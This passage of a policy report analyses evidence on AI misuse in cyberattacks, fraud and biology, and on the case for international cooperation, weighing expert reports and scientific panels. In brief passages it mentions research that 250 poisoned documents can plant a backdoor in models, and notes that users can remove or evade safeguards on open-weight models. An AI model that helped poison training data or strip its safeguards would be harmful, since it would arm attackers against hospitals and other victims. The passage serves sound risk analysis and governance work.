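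The NCSC's finding is better evidence of likelihood than any simulation because it concerns real attacks, but the agency did not say how much such attacks increased. The finding also gives only a rough idea of severity. According to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026), some attacks caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold for further activity. One of the tools was reportedly used to break into a major institution, the European Commission, in October.

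Only three weeks earlier, on 3 November, the agency's head warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but experts had yet to see exploitation increase in line with the surge in newly discovered software flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). In September, software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). These statements are compatible if attackers were mostly using AI against old weaknesses that organisations had left open, as the agency described. They could also reflect delays in reporting attacks and investigating how they happened.

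The rate of the most serious incidents shows no clear effect from AI. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that the NCSC was handling about four nationally significant incidents a week earlier in 2026, a rate that had been fairly steady since the previous October. Most of the incidents came from foreign governments. This count covers all causes and predates the rise in September, so it is useful mainly as a baseline. If AI is making severe attacks more common as well as minor ones, the count should start to rise.

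INTERPOL, the international police organisation, sees a similar pattern elsewhere. In a contribution to the Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026), it describes AI as accelerating existing criminal markets, most visibly in crimes that were already easy to repeat on a large scale, such as online scams, identity theft and ransomware. Its regional assessments list AI-enabled deepfake scams as a key concern in Asia and the South Pacific, and AI-driven fraud as an emerging one in Africa.

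### How much fraud does AI cause?

Fraud has the best loss figures of the three types of misuse. The FBI linked $893 million in losses to AI-related scams in 2025, or about $40,000 per complaint. The typical victim probably lost less, because a few very large thefts can raise the average and people often don't report small losses.

The share of losses that AI caused is much less certain than the total. It depends on how many scams involved AI and on how many of those would have failed without it:

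losses caused by AI = total losses × share involving AI × share of those that needed AI

The FBI's figure of about 4% is probably a low estimate of the share of losses that involved AI. No official figure exists for how much of that money would not have been lost without AI. If AI was involved in 20% of the nearly $21 billion in American losses, but three-quarters of that money would have gone to fraudsters anyway, AI would have caused 5% of the total, or about $1 billion. If the FBI had found every AI scam and half of them needed AI, the figure would be about $450 million. If AI was involved in half of all losses and half of those needed it, AI would have caused more than $5 billion. All three estimates are consistent with the records.

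UK Finance's total for push payment fraud also covers scams both with and without AI. A rise in the total wouldn't show that AI was responsible, because fraud can also grow when more people bank online or criminal groups open more call centres. INTERPOL notes that AI may be only one factor within a broader scheme. Investigators could learn more by comparing similar scams with and without AI, for example by measuring how often victims pay.

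### The missing evidence of actual misuse

The Paris Peace Forum argued in July 2026 that the most important gap in governing AI-related cyber risk is the lack of evidence about actual misuse. Governments and developers have spent several years improving pre-release tests of what models can do, but records of what attackers do with them have lagged behind. In the Forum's view, policymakers can now assume that attackers use AI, but they need to know how much attackers gain from it and how much harm follows.

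AI misuse is hard to measure partly because no one sees a whole attack. For example, a criminal might use an AI model to help plan a break-in at a hospital and then copy patient records.

| Observer | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The criminal's requests to the model | Whether the break-in succeeded |
| Network security provider | Unusual traffic on the hospital's network | The requests, or whether AI was involved |
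| Device security provider | Suspicious activity on the hospital's computers | Whether AI was involved |

The developer might ban the account without learning that the target was a hospital. The two security companies might record an ordinary theft. If the criminal had used an open-weight model on a private computer, the developer would see nothing. The Forum reports that malicious activity is moving towards such models, so developers could see less of the misuse as it grows.

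Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The accounts are useful evidence of what people try to do with its models. But they can't tell us how many attacks took place, because one attacker can open several accounts, a banned user may never have harmed anyone, and the attackers Anthropic didn't detect are missing.

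There is also no agreed standard for marking an incident as AI-related, which makes trends especially hard to interpret. The Forum cites industry data in which AI-enabled operations by attackers rose about 89% in 2025. Some of that increase is probably real, but better detection alone could produce a similar figure. If criminals carried out 200 AI-assisted attacks in each of two years, and investigators recognised AI in 10% of them in the first year and 19% in the second, the recorded number would rise by 90%, from 20 to 38.

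The Forum scheduled the first release of a yearly AI-Cyber Threat Index for its November 2026 meeting. It plans to combine information that AI developers, security companies and other partners already publish or choose to share, including data on abuse of models, software flaws, criminal marketplaces and the effects on poorly defended victims such as hospitals and charities. The index is meant to assess how effective AI misuse is, what it adds to attackers' abilities and what damage it does, rather than track individual incidents.

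This would be a real improvement on separate company reports, but because sharing is voluntary, a company may prefer to publish the attacks it stopped over the ones it missed. The Forum also concedes that even combined records may not show whether AI materially improved an attack. A common label would help investigators count AI-assisted attacks consistently, but to work out what AI added, they would still need to compare those attackers with ones who didn't have it.

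The Forum has an interest in the argument because it is asking others to join its own project, but the argument is largely right for cyberattacks. Governments would learn more from a reliable count of real break-ins than from another simulated one. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, because waiting for records of misuse could mean waiting for a catastrophe. Laboratory trials with current models would be more useful there.

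### How should this change an estimate?

For cyberattacks, the evidence supports a clear increase in likelihood, especially for organisations that haven't fixed known weaknesses. For example, a company that faced 200 serious attempts a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, would have about a 2% chance of at least one break-in that year. If cheap AI agents tripled the number of attempts, the chance would rise to about 6%, even if the attempts were no more skilful. If the company then fixed enough weaknesses to halve the success rate, the chance would fall to about 3%. The NCSC found that basic precautions stop nearly all these attacks, which is a reason to expect such fixes to help.

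There is less evidence on the severity of cyberattacks. The recorded effects are mostly familiar, so assessors have little reason yet to raise their estimates of the average loss. The Zero Energy result is a reason to take the worst case more seriously, because a model that can get through a hardened network on its own could eventually threaten targets that only the most skilled attackers could threaten before. NCSC responded to the result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), in which it tells all organisations that progress in AI has changed their risks. Experts who estimated the chance of a catastrophe in late 2025 did so before a model had broken through any of these ranges, and their estimates for cyberattacks need updating.

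For biology, the laboratory trial supports a small increase in likelihood, with a wide range around it. If an assessor had thought that novices had a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of carrying out a successful attack without AI, multiplying by the trial's ratio of 1.32 would raise that to 1.32 in 10,000, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.4. This assumes that the ratio holds for everything an attack requires beyond the trial's tasks, which nobody has tested. The upper end should be higher than 2.4 because models have improved so much since mid-2025. Neither study measured how much damage an attack would do, so neither is a reason to change the estimate of severity. But if a successful attack would cost $1 trillion, even an increase from 1 to 1.32 in 10,000 would add $32 million a year to the expected harm.

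Criminals will almost certainly use AI for fraud somewhere this year, so the useful questions are how often and at what cost. A bank should start from its recent losses and adjust them for growth. It should not add a separate sum for AI fraud, because last year's losses already include scams that used AI, whether or not anyone recognised them as such. It should change its estimate of the loss per case only if its own records show larger thefts. The national total could still rise a great deal if AI lets the same criminals call ten times as many people.

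## Why might adversarial misuse need a shared international response?

A government can do a lot about AI misuse by itself, such as making companies fix known weaknesses, regulating developers on its territory and prosecuting criminals within its reach. The case for a shared response is that governments could prevent some of the remaining harm by acting together. It rests on three claims: misuse crosses borders, attackers can choose the least protected model or country, and information about attacks is scattered. All three are largely true, but governments also need a reason to cooperate, and they have a much better reason for some kinds of misuse than for others.

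### Misuse across borders

Some attacks on AI models cross borders before they reach a victim. *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes 2025 research that found as few as 250 malicious documents could put a backdoor (a hidden weakness an attacker can use later) into models of very different sizes. An attacker in one country could post such documents online, a developer in another could unknowingly train an open-weight model on them, and a hospital in a third could install that model. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that cross-border harms are inherent in AI supply chains and that legal remedies for them remain underdeveloped.

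The fact that misuse crosses a border is, by itself, a weak reason for an international agreement. If a pupil uses a foreign app to make fake nude pictures of a classmate, the school and the local police can still do most of what is needed. Rice and Lindsey Curtet consider global governance too costly and slow to deal with every cross-border effect. Global governance is most useful when the countries that suffer the harm can't stop it and the country that could has little reason to, as with a scam call centre whose victims all live abroad.

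### Attackers look for the weakest link

Suppose five countries each host one AI service, and the models are equally capable. Four of the services block 95% of harmful requests and the fifth blocks 20%. On average they block 80%, so an attacker who picked a service at random would succeed 20% of the time. But an attacker who can choose will use the fifth service and succeed 80% of the time.

| Change in safeguards | Success rate of an attacker who can choose |
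|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| The four strict services go from 95% to 99% | 80% |
| The fifth service goes from 20% to 60% | 40% |
| The fifth service goes from 20% to 95% | 5% |

Economists call this a weakest-link problem. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) applied the term to public goods, which everyone can use without leaving less for others. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines how much of the good everyone gets, while under the opposite "best-shot" rule, the largest does.

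The example assumes that attackers can find and reach the weakest service, and that its model is good enough for their purpose. If a stricter service has a better model, an attacker should prefer it only when its answers are worth more than 16 times as much, because a request there is one-sixteenth as likely to succeed. Such a large difference is probably rare in fraud, where an ordinary model can write a convincing script. It may be common in advanced cyberattacks, where a model that can't get into a well-defended network is of little use even if its safeguards are weak. Countries that host the most capable models can therefore prevent some misuse without waiting for other countries.

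Equal safeguards would not solve the whole problem either. If all five services blocked 95% of requests and their failures were independent, an attacker who tried each service once would have a 23% chance of succeeding at least once. To reduce that chance, the services would have to warn one another about users they had blocked.

Companies can also move to avoid stricter regulation, a practice called regulatory arbitrage that Bengio and colleagues warn about. A country that tightened its safeguards alone might then lose a company while its citizens still faced the same attacks from abroad.

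### What open-weight models change

Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, which can reduce the share of harmful requests blocked to almost zero. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says such models "come with no undo button". One developer's release can therefore lower the minimum level of protection for every country, and no later agreement can raise it again for that model.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. If the gap is six months, safeguards on closed services delay an attacker by about six months but don't stop the attack permanently. The delay still helps defenders who fix their systems before the open model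 arrives, but a company that took nine months would be exposed for three.

This makes agreements about online services less valuable and agreements about new releases more valuable. Casper and colleagues want developers to test, before releasing a model, what it could do if someone deliberately retrained it for harm. They also recommend filtering dangerous material out of the training data, currently the hardest safeguard for users to remove. Unlike a ban, both measures would keep the benefits of open models for research and customisation.

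Casper and colleagues call managing the misuse of open-weight models "a shared international interest", but they also think that prevention alone is unreliable once the weights are public. They therefore give equal prominence to making society more resilient, including by fixing software flaws faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA worldwide. Screening could fail if even one supplier didn't check orders, because someone who wanted a dangerous sequence could look for that supplier.

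### Scattered information

The AI developer and the security companies that each see part of an attack may be in different countries, so no single regulator can order them all to hand over records. Rice and Lindsey Curtet argue that governments should make it a top priority to create guidelines and platforms for developers to report misuse. They note that developers have already traced some activity to specific groups, in some cases before any harm occurred.

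Existing channels for reporting software flaws may not be enough. According to *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, weaknesses in AI systems often fit these channels badly. For example, a hidden instruction that fools one company's model may also work on other models, so reporting it only to that company would leave the others exposed.

But countries can share information without a new treaty. By early 2025, an INTERPOL centre that brings together police and industry experts had sent more than 800 reports on cybercrime to police in over 150 countries. Sharing more widely isn't always better. Details of an unfixed flaw would help attackers if even one recipient leaked them, so the most sensitive warnings may have to stay within a small group.

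### Two different cooperation problems

*Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) describes AI risk management as a collective action problem. Everyone would benefit from responsible development, but each company or country has reasons to put its own interests first. That description is too broad to guide government policy, as two small games show.

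Suppose two states can each pay 3 for safeguards. In one game, the safeguards are worth 10 to each state, but only if both states have them, because an attacker could otherwise work from the unprotected one. In the other game, each state's safeguards are worth 2 to itself and 2 to the other state, whether or not the other state has safeguards too.

| | Safeguards work only together | Each state's safeguards help both |
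|---|---|---|
| Both act | 7 each | 1 each |
| Only one acts | −3 for that state, 0 for the other | −1 for that state, 2 for the other |
| Neither acts | 0 each | 0 each |

When safeguards work only if both states adopt them, mutual action is stable, because a state that dropped out would see its payoff fall from 7 to 0. Mutual inaction is stable too, because a state that acted alone would lose 3. This is an assurance game, in which each state is willing to act if it trusts the other to do the same. If a state thinks the other will act with probability q, its expected payoff from acting is 10q − 3, so it should act if q is above 30%.

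The more states that must act together, the harder it is for each to trust that all the others will. Suppose 13 states must all act, and each thinks that every other state is 90% likely to do so, independently. The chance that all 12 others will act is 0.9¹², or about 28%, so each state should hold back even though it thinks each partner is reliable.

When each state's safeguards help both, a state always gains 1 by not adding its own. It gets 2 instead of 1 if the other state acts, and 0 instead of −1 if the other doesn't. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't solve it, because a state that was certain its partner would act would still do better by not acting. Barrett (1999) notes that an international system without a central authority may not be able to sustain the better outcome, in which both act, especially if the states play only once.

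Repeated dealings can help states cooperate. If each state responds to shirking by never cooperating again, a shirker gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round. Cooperating is then the better choice as long as the chance of each further round is above 50%. A penalty of more than 1 for shirking would also make cooperation worthwhile.

The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, dealt with both problems. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, explains that once enough countries had signed, the treaty imposed trade sanctions on those that refused to comply. The sanctions made free-riding expensive, and waiting for enough signatures reassured countries that they would not be acting alone. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change applied only to 38 wealthy countries, which gave more than 150 others a reason to free-ride. Anomaly adds that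 the ozone chemicals had fairly cheap substitutes, while cutting greenhouse gases was much more expensive. Sanctions over AI safeguards would probably also work best where the safeguards were cheap, and countries would need a way to tell who had adopted them.

### Which misuse fits which game?

Safeguards against biological weapons are closest to the assurance game. A pandemic could reach any country, and one unguarded model or DNA supplier could undo much of the others' work. But this depends on governments seeing the danger the same way. If a lax state could get 8 from extra business while the other state acted, it would prefer that to the 7 from acting too, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites research concluding that AI governance in general can be either game, depending on the payoffs.

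Action against fraud is closer to the prisoner's dilemma. A country that closes scam call centres pays for the police and courts, while much of the benefit goes to people abroad. If nearly all the victims are foreign, its incentive is even weaker than in the example. Wealthier countries could change this by paying for some of the police work or offering help with other crimes in return.

Cyberattacks fit neither game neatly. Safeguards on models have a weakest link, but repairing widely used software is closer to the best-shot rule, since one good fix can protect everyone who installs it. A large state may pay for the fix by itself if the benefit to its own companies exceeds the cost. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) says that powerful states could supply some AI safety in this way, but warns that uncoordinated action by great powers could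 intensify competition between them.

Laboratory evidence suggests that weakest-link problems are easier to solve than best-shot ones. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer report that theory predicts the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule, and that their experiments strongly confirmed this. This is mildly encouraging for biological safeguards, but the players moved one after another, and a government often can't see whether another has done its part.

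### Objections to a shared response

International agreements take time, and AI changes quickly. A rule written for the best closed model could be out of date within a year if open-weight models caught up during negotiations. Bengio and colleagues also warn that international coordination limits national sovereignty and leaves less room to experiment with different rules. If five countries agree at the start on one way to report AI incidents, they may never find out that another works better. Trying five ways first would let them all copy the best one. These are good reasons to avoid detailed global rules for particular models, but they matter less for a list of emergency contacts, which takes little negotiation and is easy to change.

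Existing law already covers much of the misuse. Stealing money with a cloned voice is fraud, just as it is when a human does the impersonation, and Rice and Lindsey Curtet point out that international law applies to states' use of any technology. In early 2025 they found no new kinds of cyberattack that depended on AI, and Britain's cyber agency still found none in November 2026. This is a strong argument against creating new AI-specific offences but a much weaker one against further cooperation, because police still struggle to identify attackers and prosecute them across borders. Criminal law also acts mostly after the harm is done, which would be far too late for a pandemic.

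National defence may prevent more cyberattacks than any international agreement. A well-maintained network is harder to break into whichever model the attacker uses and wherever the attacker works. Rice and Lindsey Curtet themselves recommend urgent investment in defence because governments have so little influence over attackers. For cyberattacks, this is probably the most convincing objection to the need for a shared response, but not every country has the money or specialists to follow the advice. Rice and Lindsey Curtet suggest helping these countries through international funds, such as the World Bank's fund for cybersecurity. This would also be a shared response, and it would not need the consent of governments that shelter attackers.

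States also carry out attacks, and an agreement on commercial safeguards would do little to stop an intelligence service that has its own model. But rival states may still share an interest in keeping criminals and terrorists from using AI, even while they spy on each other. That shared interest would also be a reason for an incident channel between the United States and China. The hardest cases are states that use or tolerate criminal groups, because their stated interest in cooperation may not be real.

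### What should be internationalised?

Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, offer a way to choose which issues need international governance. They look for four factors that give states a reason to cooperate:

- **Cross-border externalities:** one country's choices harm people in another, as when a lax AI service helps a foreign fraudster.
- **Regulatory arbitrage:** companies can escape a rule by moving.
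- **Uneven governance capacity:** some countries lack the staff or equipment to do the work alone, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities.
- **Interoperability:** national systems need to work together. For example, a label that marks a video as AI-generated is of little use abroad if foreign software can't read it.

They applied these factors to nine policy areas and found that five would benefit strongly from internationalisation.

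| Strong benefits | Lower or mixed benefits |
|---|---|
| Oversight of companies that rent out computing power | Data privacy |
| Tracing the origin of content | Tracing the origin of training data |
| Model evaluations | Chip distribution |
| Incident monitoring | Reducing bias |
| Risk management protocols | |

*What should be internationalised in AI Governance?* recommends national governance or lighter internationalisation for the areas with lower or mixed benefits. It is a summary from the Centre for Future Generations, one of the organisations behind the study.

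The results support shared testing and incident monitoring, which would both help against misuse. But states may not cooperate even when the joint benefit is large. In the prisoner's dilemma above, both states would be better off if both acted, yet each has a reason not to. The four factors are therefore more useful for deciding what governments should discuss than for predicting what they will agree on. Bengio and colleagues list the same four problems, but this isn't independent support, since Stephen Clare worked on both publications.

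### A five-step test for existing rules

After governments decide that a risk needs international attention, they must still choose between using existing rules and writing new ones. Rice and Lindsey Curtet propose five steps for AI-driven cyber risks. An example of such a risk would be criminals using AI agents to break into hospitals in several countries and steal patient records.

1. **Check the scope.** Officials ask whether the risk falls within existing cybersecurity frameworks. It does, because breaking into a computer is a crime under the Budapest Convention whether or not the criminal uses AI.
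2. **Evaluate the existing measures.** They then ask whether those frameworks reduce every part of the risk in practice. Police can request evidence from abroad, for example, but an AI agent may attack many more hospitals before the evidence arrives.
3. **Identify the gaps.** They list what the rules miss and ask whether extra measures could fix it. Perhaps the AI developer has no duty to report the suspicious requests it saw.
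4. **Compare the costs.** They weigh the money, staff and time needed to adapt the old framework against those needed to create a new one. A reporting duty and a faster contact point would probably cost much less than a new treaty.
5. **Decide and plan.** They choose to adapt the framework or build another, and draw up a plan for carrying out the decision. In this case they would probably adapt it.

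The answer could be different for an open-weight model that makes such break-ins easier. Publishing a model differs from breaking into a computer, so cybercrime laws may not cover the release. If they don't, officials would have a better reason to consider new rules.

The method is useful for curbing the habit of proposing a new institution for every new technology. However, none of its steps involves checking whether other states would accept the result. A new treaty could rank first at the fourth step and still fail because one major AI power refused to join. Rice and Lindsey Curtet describe the method as provisional and think a mature version could also guide decisions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

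### Forms of response compared

The forms of cooperation differ most in how much they need from other countries, and in what happens when some refuse.

| Form of response | What it needs from others | If some countries stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Quick, honest reports and care with sensitive details | Members still benefit, but miss some attacks |
| Shared testing | Common methods and enough access to models | Members can still compare their own results |
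| Common safeguards | Adoption by every important supplier | Attackers can move to the suppliers outside |
| Law enforcement cooperation | Similar laws, usable evidence and a willingness to arrest | Criminals can operate from the countries outside |
| Prohibitions | Restraint by every capable state, and a way to check it | Members may fear falling behind and leave |

Incident alerts and shared testing are the easiest measures to start because they need only two countries. Sending an alert can harm the sender, for example by revealing an embarrassing break-in, so each member may prefer to receive more alerts than it shares. But a group can limit its alerts to members that contribute, and the threat of exclusion makes it harder to free-ride. Economists call this kind of benefit a club good, meaning something that people can share but also withhold from outsiders.

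*Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security* recommends common benchmarks and test environments, so that test results are comparable across countries. This would most help countries that lack their own specialists. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, could help states pool their testing resources. They add that much of the work to encourage responsible AI development can start without a formal agreement among states.

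Law enforcement cooperation requires evidence that foreign courts will accept and a government willing to act on it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes standard procedures for sharing information, investigating jointly and collecting evidence, with the Budapest Convention as a model. These procedures would save time when governments are willing to cooperate, but they can't force a government to make arrests.

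Shared safeguards and prohibitions offer the most protection against the worst misuse, but they are also the easiest for countries outside the agreement to undermine. In the example of the five AI services, the attacker's success rate would still be 80% if only the four strict countries reached an agreement. Those four could offer the fifth country money or technical help, threaten it with trade sanctions, or put more effort into defences that work without its agreement.

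## How do scientists from different countries reach agreed findings on AI risk?

Governments are more likely to cooperate against AI misuse if they agree on how dangerous it is. Three international projects try to give them shared findings. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI, and the Singapore Consensus sets priorities for safety research. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers the benefits and risks of AI and published its first report in July 2026.

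### Who writes the findings, and who can change them?

Leaders at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for the Safety Report, and the British government chose the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the rules for the first edition. The chair appoints the writers and has the final say on scope and wording, while governments nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts. For the 2026 edition, outside specialists read early drafts. The advisory panel, senior researchers, companies and civil society groups then read a combined draft, and Bengio and colleagues adopted their suggestions "where appropriate".

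If the advisers can't agree, the chair decides, and those who still object can have their view noted in a footnote or appendix. The UK government's notice *International AI Safety Report* (2024), updated in July 2025, keeps this option. A government's nominee who disliked a passage on state-backed hackers could therefore argue against it and have the objection noted, but could not delete the passage.

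The Singapore Consensus comes from a conference that Singapore organised in April 2025 and again in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* had a steering committee of 14 members, five of them from Chinese organisations. Contributors speak for themselves, not their employers, so the text does not commit any government. Singapore's government still had more influence than other governments, because staff from its digital regulator sat on the steering committee, helped coordinate the writing and worked in the secretariat.

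The Singapore Consensus has no separate section for dissent, but it has less need for one than the Safety Report does, because researchers can agree more easily on what to study than on how large a danger is. For example, one researcher might put the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic by 2030 at 1% and another at 20%, yet both could want better studies of how much AI helps an attacker.

The UN panel has the most formal appointment process. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General recommends 40 experts after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Governments can nominate candidates, but the resolution gives them no power to approve or amend the panel's reports.

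This deliberately departs from the practice of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries governments approve line by line. Line-by-line approval makes it harder for governments to disown the findings later, but it lets them insist on weaker wording. Oweke writes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the AI panel worked, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested a compromise in which an advisory council could add dissenting footnotes and change the text by a two-thirds vote. The General Assembly did not create such a council.

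Governments also left the panel without rules of procedure, so its members had to work out their own methods while writing their first report. They finished in about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The climate panel takes six or seven years to produce each assessment. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes its text as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full. The members planned to consult outside experts more widely for later reports.

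### Which governments support them?

China takes part in all three projects to some degree, while the US government is absent from two and opposed the third.

| | Safety Report (2026) | Singapore Consensus (2026) | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of governments | Nominees comment on drafts | Singapore helps run it; officials from elsewhere contribute personally | Appoint the members |
| How it handles dissent | Footnotes or an appendix | No separate section | A general disclaimer |
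| China | Nominated an adviser | Staff of a state research institute contributed | Voted for the members |
| United States | Did not nominate an adviser | No government body among the contributors' employers | Voted against the members |

Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated advisers for the 2026 Safety Report. The original rules offered a place to every country that attended the Bletchley summit, including the United States. American scientists and companies are still heavily involved. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the report, and people from all five contributed to the Singapore Consensus.

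The General Assembly created the UN panel without a vote in August 2025, but the United States demanded a vote on the panel's members in February 2026. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Inquirer Plus quoted an American diplomat who refused to "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

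The United States objected to the panel before it had published anything, and two of the panel's 40 members are American. It objected mainly to the UN's authority over AI and the way the members were chosen, so better evidence about misuse is unlikely to settle the disagreement. China's vote is also weak evidence that it is concerned about misuse, because its representative asked the panel to treat capacity-building, which means helping countries develop their own skills and infrastructure, as a core issue.

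### What do they say about misuse?

All three projects find that attackers already use AI in cyberattacks, but the projects have better evidence about AI's capabilities than about the harm it causes. The UN panel cites CyberGym, a test of 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent has to reproduce known software flaws. The best models succeeded in 83.1% of the tasks in 2026, up from 22.6% a year earlier. Contributors to the 2026 Singapore Consensus warn that new models have increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%.

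That increase may mostly reflect better defence rather than more attacks. The UN panel gives a similar example from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. With help from advanced models, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Each fix makes Firefox safer for people who install it, but attackers can use the same models to find flaws that nobody has fixed.

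On biological weapons, the three groups disagree less than they seem to. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The Singapore contributors go further, saying that models beat PhD-level experts on some tests and that users can consistently get around the safeguards. The UN panel finds that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but lists the extent of the risk among the questions it can't yet answer with confidence. These findings are compatible because high test scores may not carry over to the laboratory, as Hong and colleagues concluded.

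The Singapore contributors think the science on sexual abuse images is fairly mature, and that the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users can't easily remove. They also say existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. More research would not help much with these cases unless developers also had stronger reasons to use the methods that already work.

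The UN panel pays more attention to where victims live. Models give unsafe answers more often in languages with little training data, and safeguards designed for English-speaking users may miss local forms of fraud, such as an East African mobile-money scam. The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI, so it can examine a terrorist's use of AI to make a pathogen but not a state weapons programme.

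Unlike the Delphi study, none of the three ranks risks by likelihood and severity. The Safety Report describes the evidence on each risk, the UN panel discusses "some of the most pressing" ones, and the Singapore Consensus identifies urgent research within each area. They still influence priorities by what they include. The 2025 Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. The 2026 edition leaves these out to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems, and adds scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

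The 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus divided research into assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling systems after release. The 2026 edition adds preparing society for failures and misuse, because the growing number of incidents showed that prevention was not enough. It also has a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents.

Agreement between the Safety Report, the UN panel and the Singapore Consensus is weaker evidence than it looks, because their contributors overlap. Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the Singapore steering committee. Two of the Singapore Consensus's three lead writers also worked on the Safety Report, and the UN panel cites that report repeatedly. If the Safety Report overstated a danger, the other two could easily repeat the mistake.

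### Do the reports settle for what nobody disputes?

The UN panel's report drew criticism within a week. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argues that the report presents a consensus by smoothing over disagreements that the panel is supposed to document. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to explain how it reaches conclusions, set out competing views and state how confident it is in each finding.

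A large panel risks agreeing only on uncontroversial statements. If a panel of 40 experts required unanimity, and each expert independently had a 95% chance of accepting a contested claim, the panel would accept only about 13% of such claims (0.95⁴⁰). Requiring only "broad consensus" avoids this problem, but readers then can't tell whether two members objected to a finding or fifteen did.

The report is more direct than this criticism suggests. The panel writes that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions, and it lists what it does not know. But it often leaves the reason for the uncertainty unclear, which makes it harder for governments to decide how to respond. On biological misuse, for example, they should pay for studies if nobody has done the right ones, but they need to hear both arguments if experts have read the same studies and disagree.

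Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel gives too much prominence to advanced AI and catastrophic risk, and too little to the everyday harms of existing systems. This objection is partly unfair, since only one of the seven chapters on specific subjects is mainly about security, and others cover human rights, work and child safety. But the panel does not explain how it chose the most pressing risks. That omission matters more now that Bengio and colleagues have narrowed the scope of their report, partly to complement the UN panel's work. If the UN panel says little about bias or privacy, neither report will cover that subject well.

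Another dispute concerns the panel's funding and independence. Its donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation. Oweke notes that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed. Candidates had to disclose their interests when nominated, but Tucker and colleagues point out that the report contains no declarations from individual members. They stress that this is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. Publishing the declarations would still be an easy way to let outsiders check for conflicts of interest.

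### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI improves faster than evidence about its risks arrives. A government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The UN panel adopts the same idea.

How much evidence a government needs depends on what it can undo. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and would prevent $200 million of harm a year if a suspected danger is real. Researchers will know for certain in two years, and the government is planning for ten. If p is the chance that the danger is real, acting now is worthwhile above these levels:

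| Situation | Break-even equation ($ million) | Act now if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| The government can drop the rule, or adopt it later, once the evidence arrives | 400p = 20 | 5% |
| The rule stays for ten years whatever the evidence shows | 400p = 20 + 80(1 − p) | 21% |
| The government can drop the rule, but adopting it later won't stop the harm | 1,900p = 20(1 − p) | 1% |

In the first case, the government pays $20 million for two years of protection that would prevent $400 million of harm if the danger is real. A rule that is hard to repeal needs much stronger evidence, because the government may pay another $80 million for nothing. The third case resembles the release of a dangerous open-weight model, where waiting gives up the only chance to prevent the harm. Governments can make early action less risky by giving rules an expiry date.

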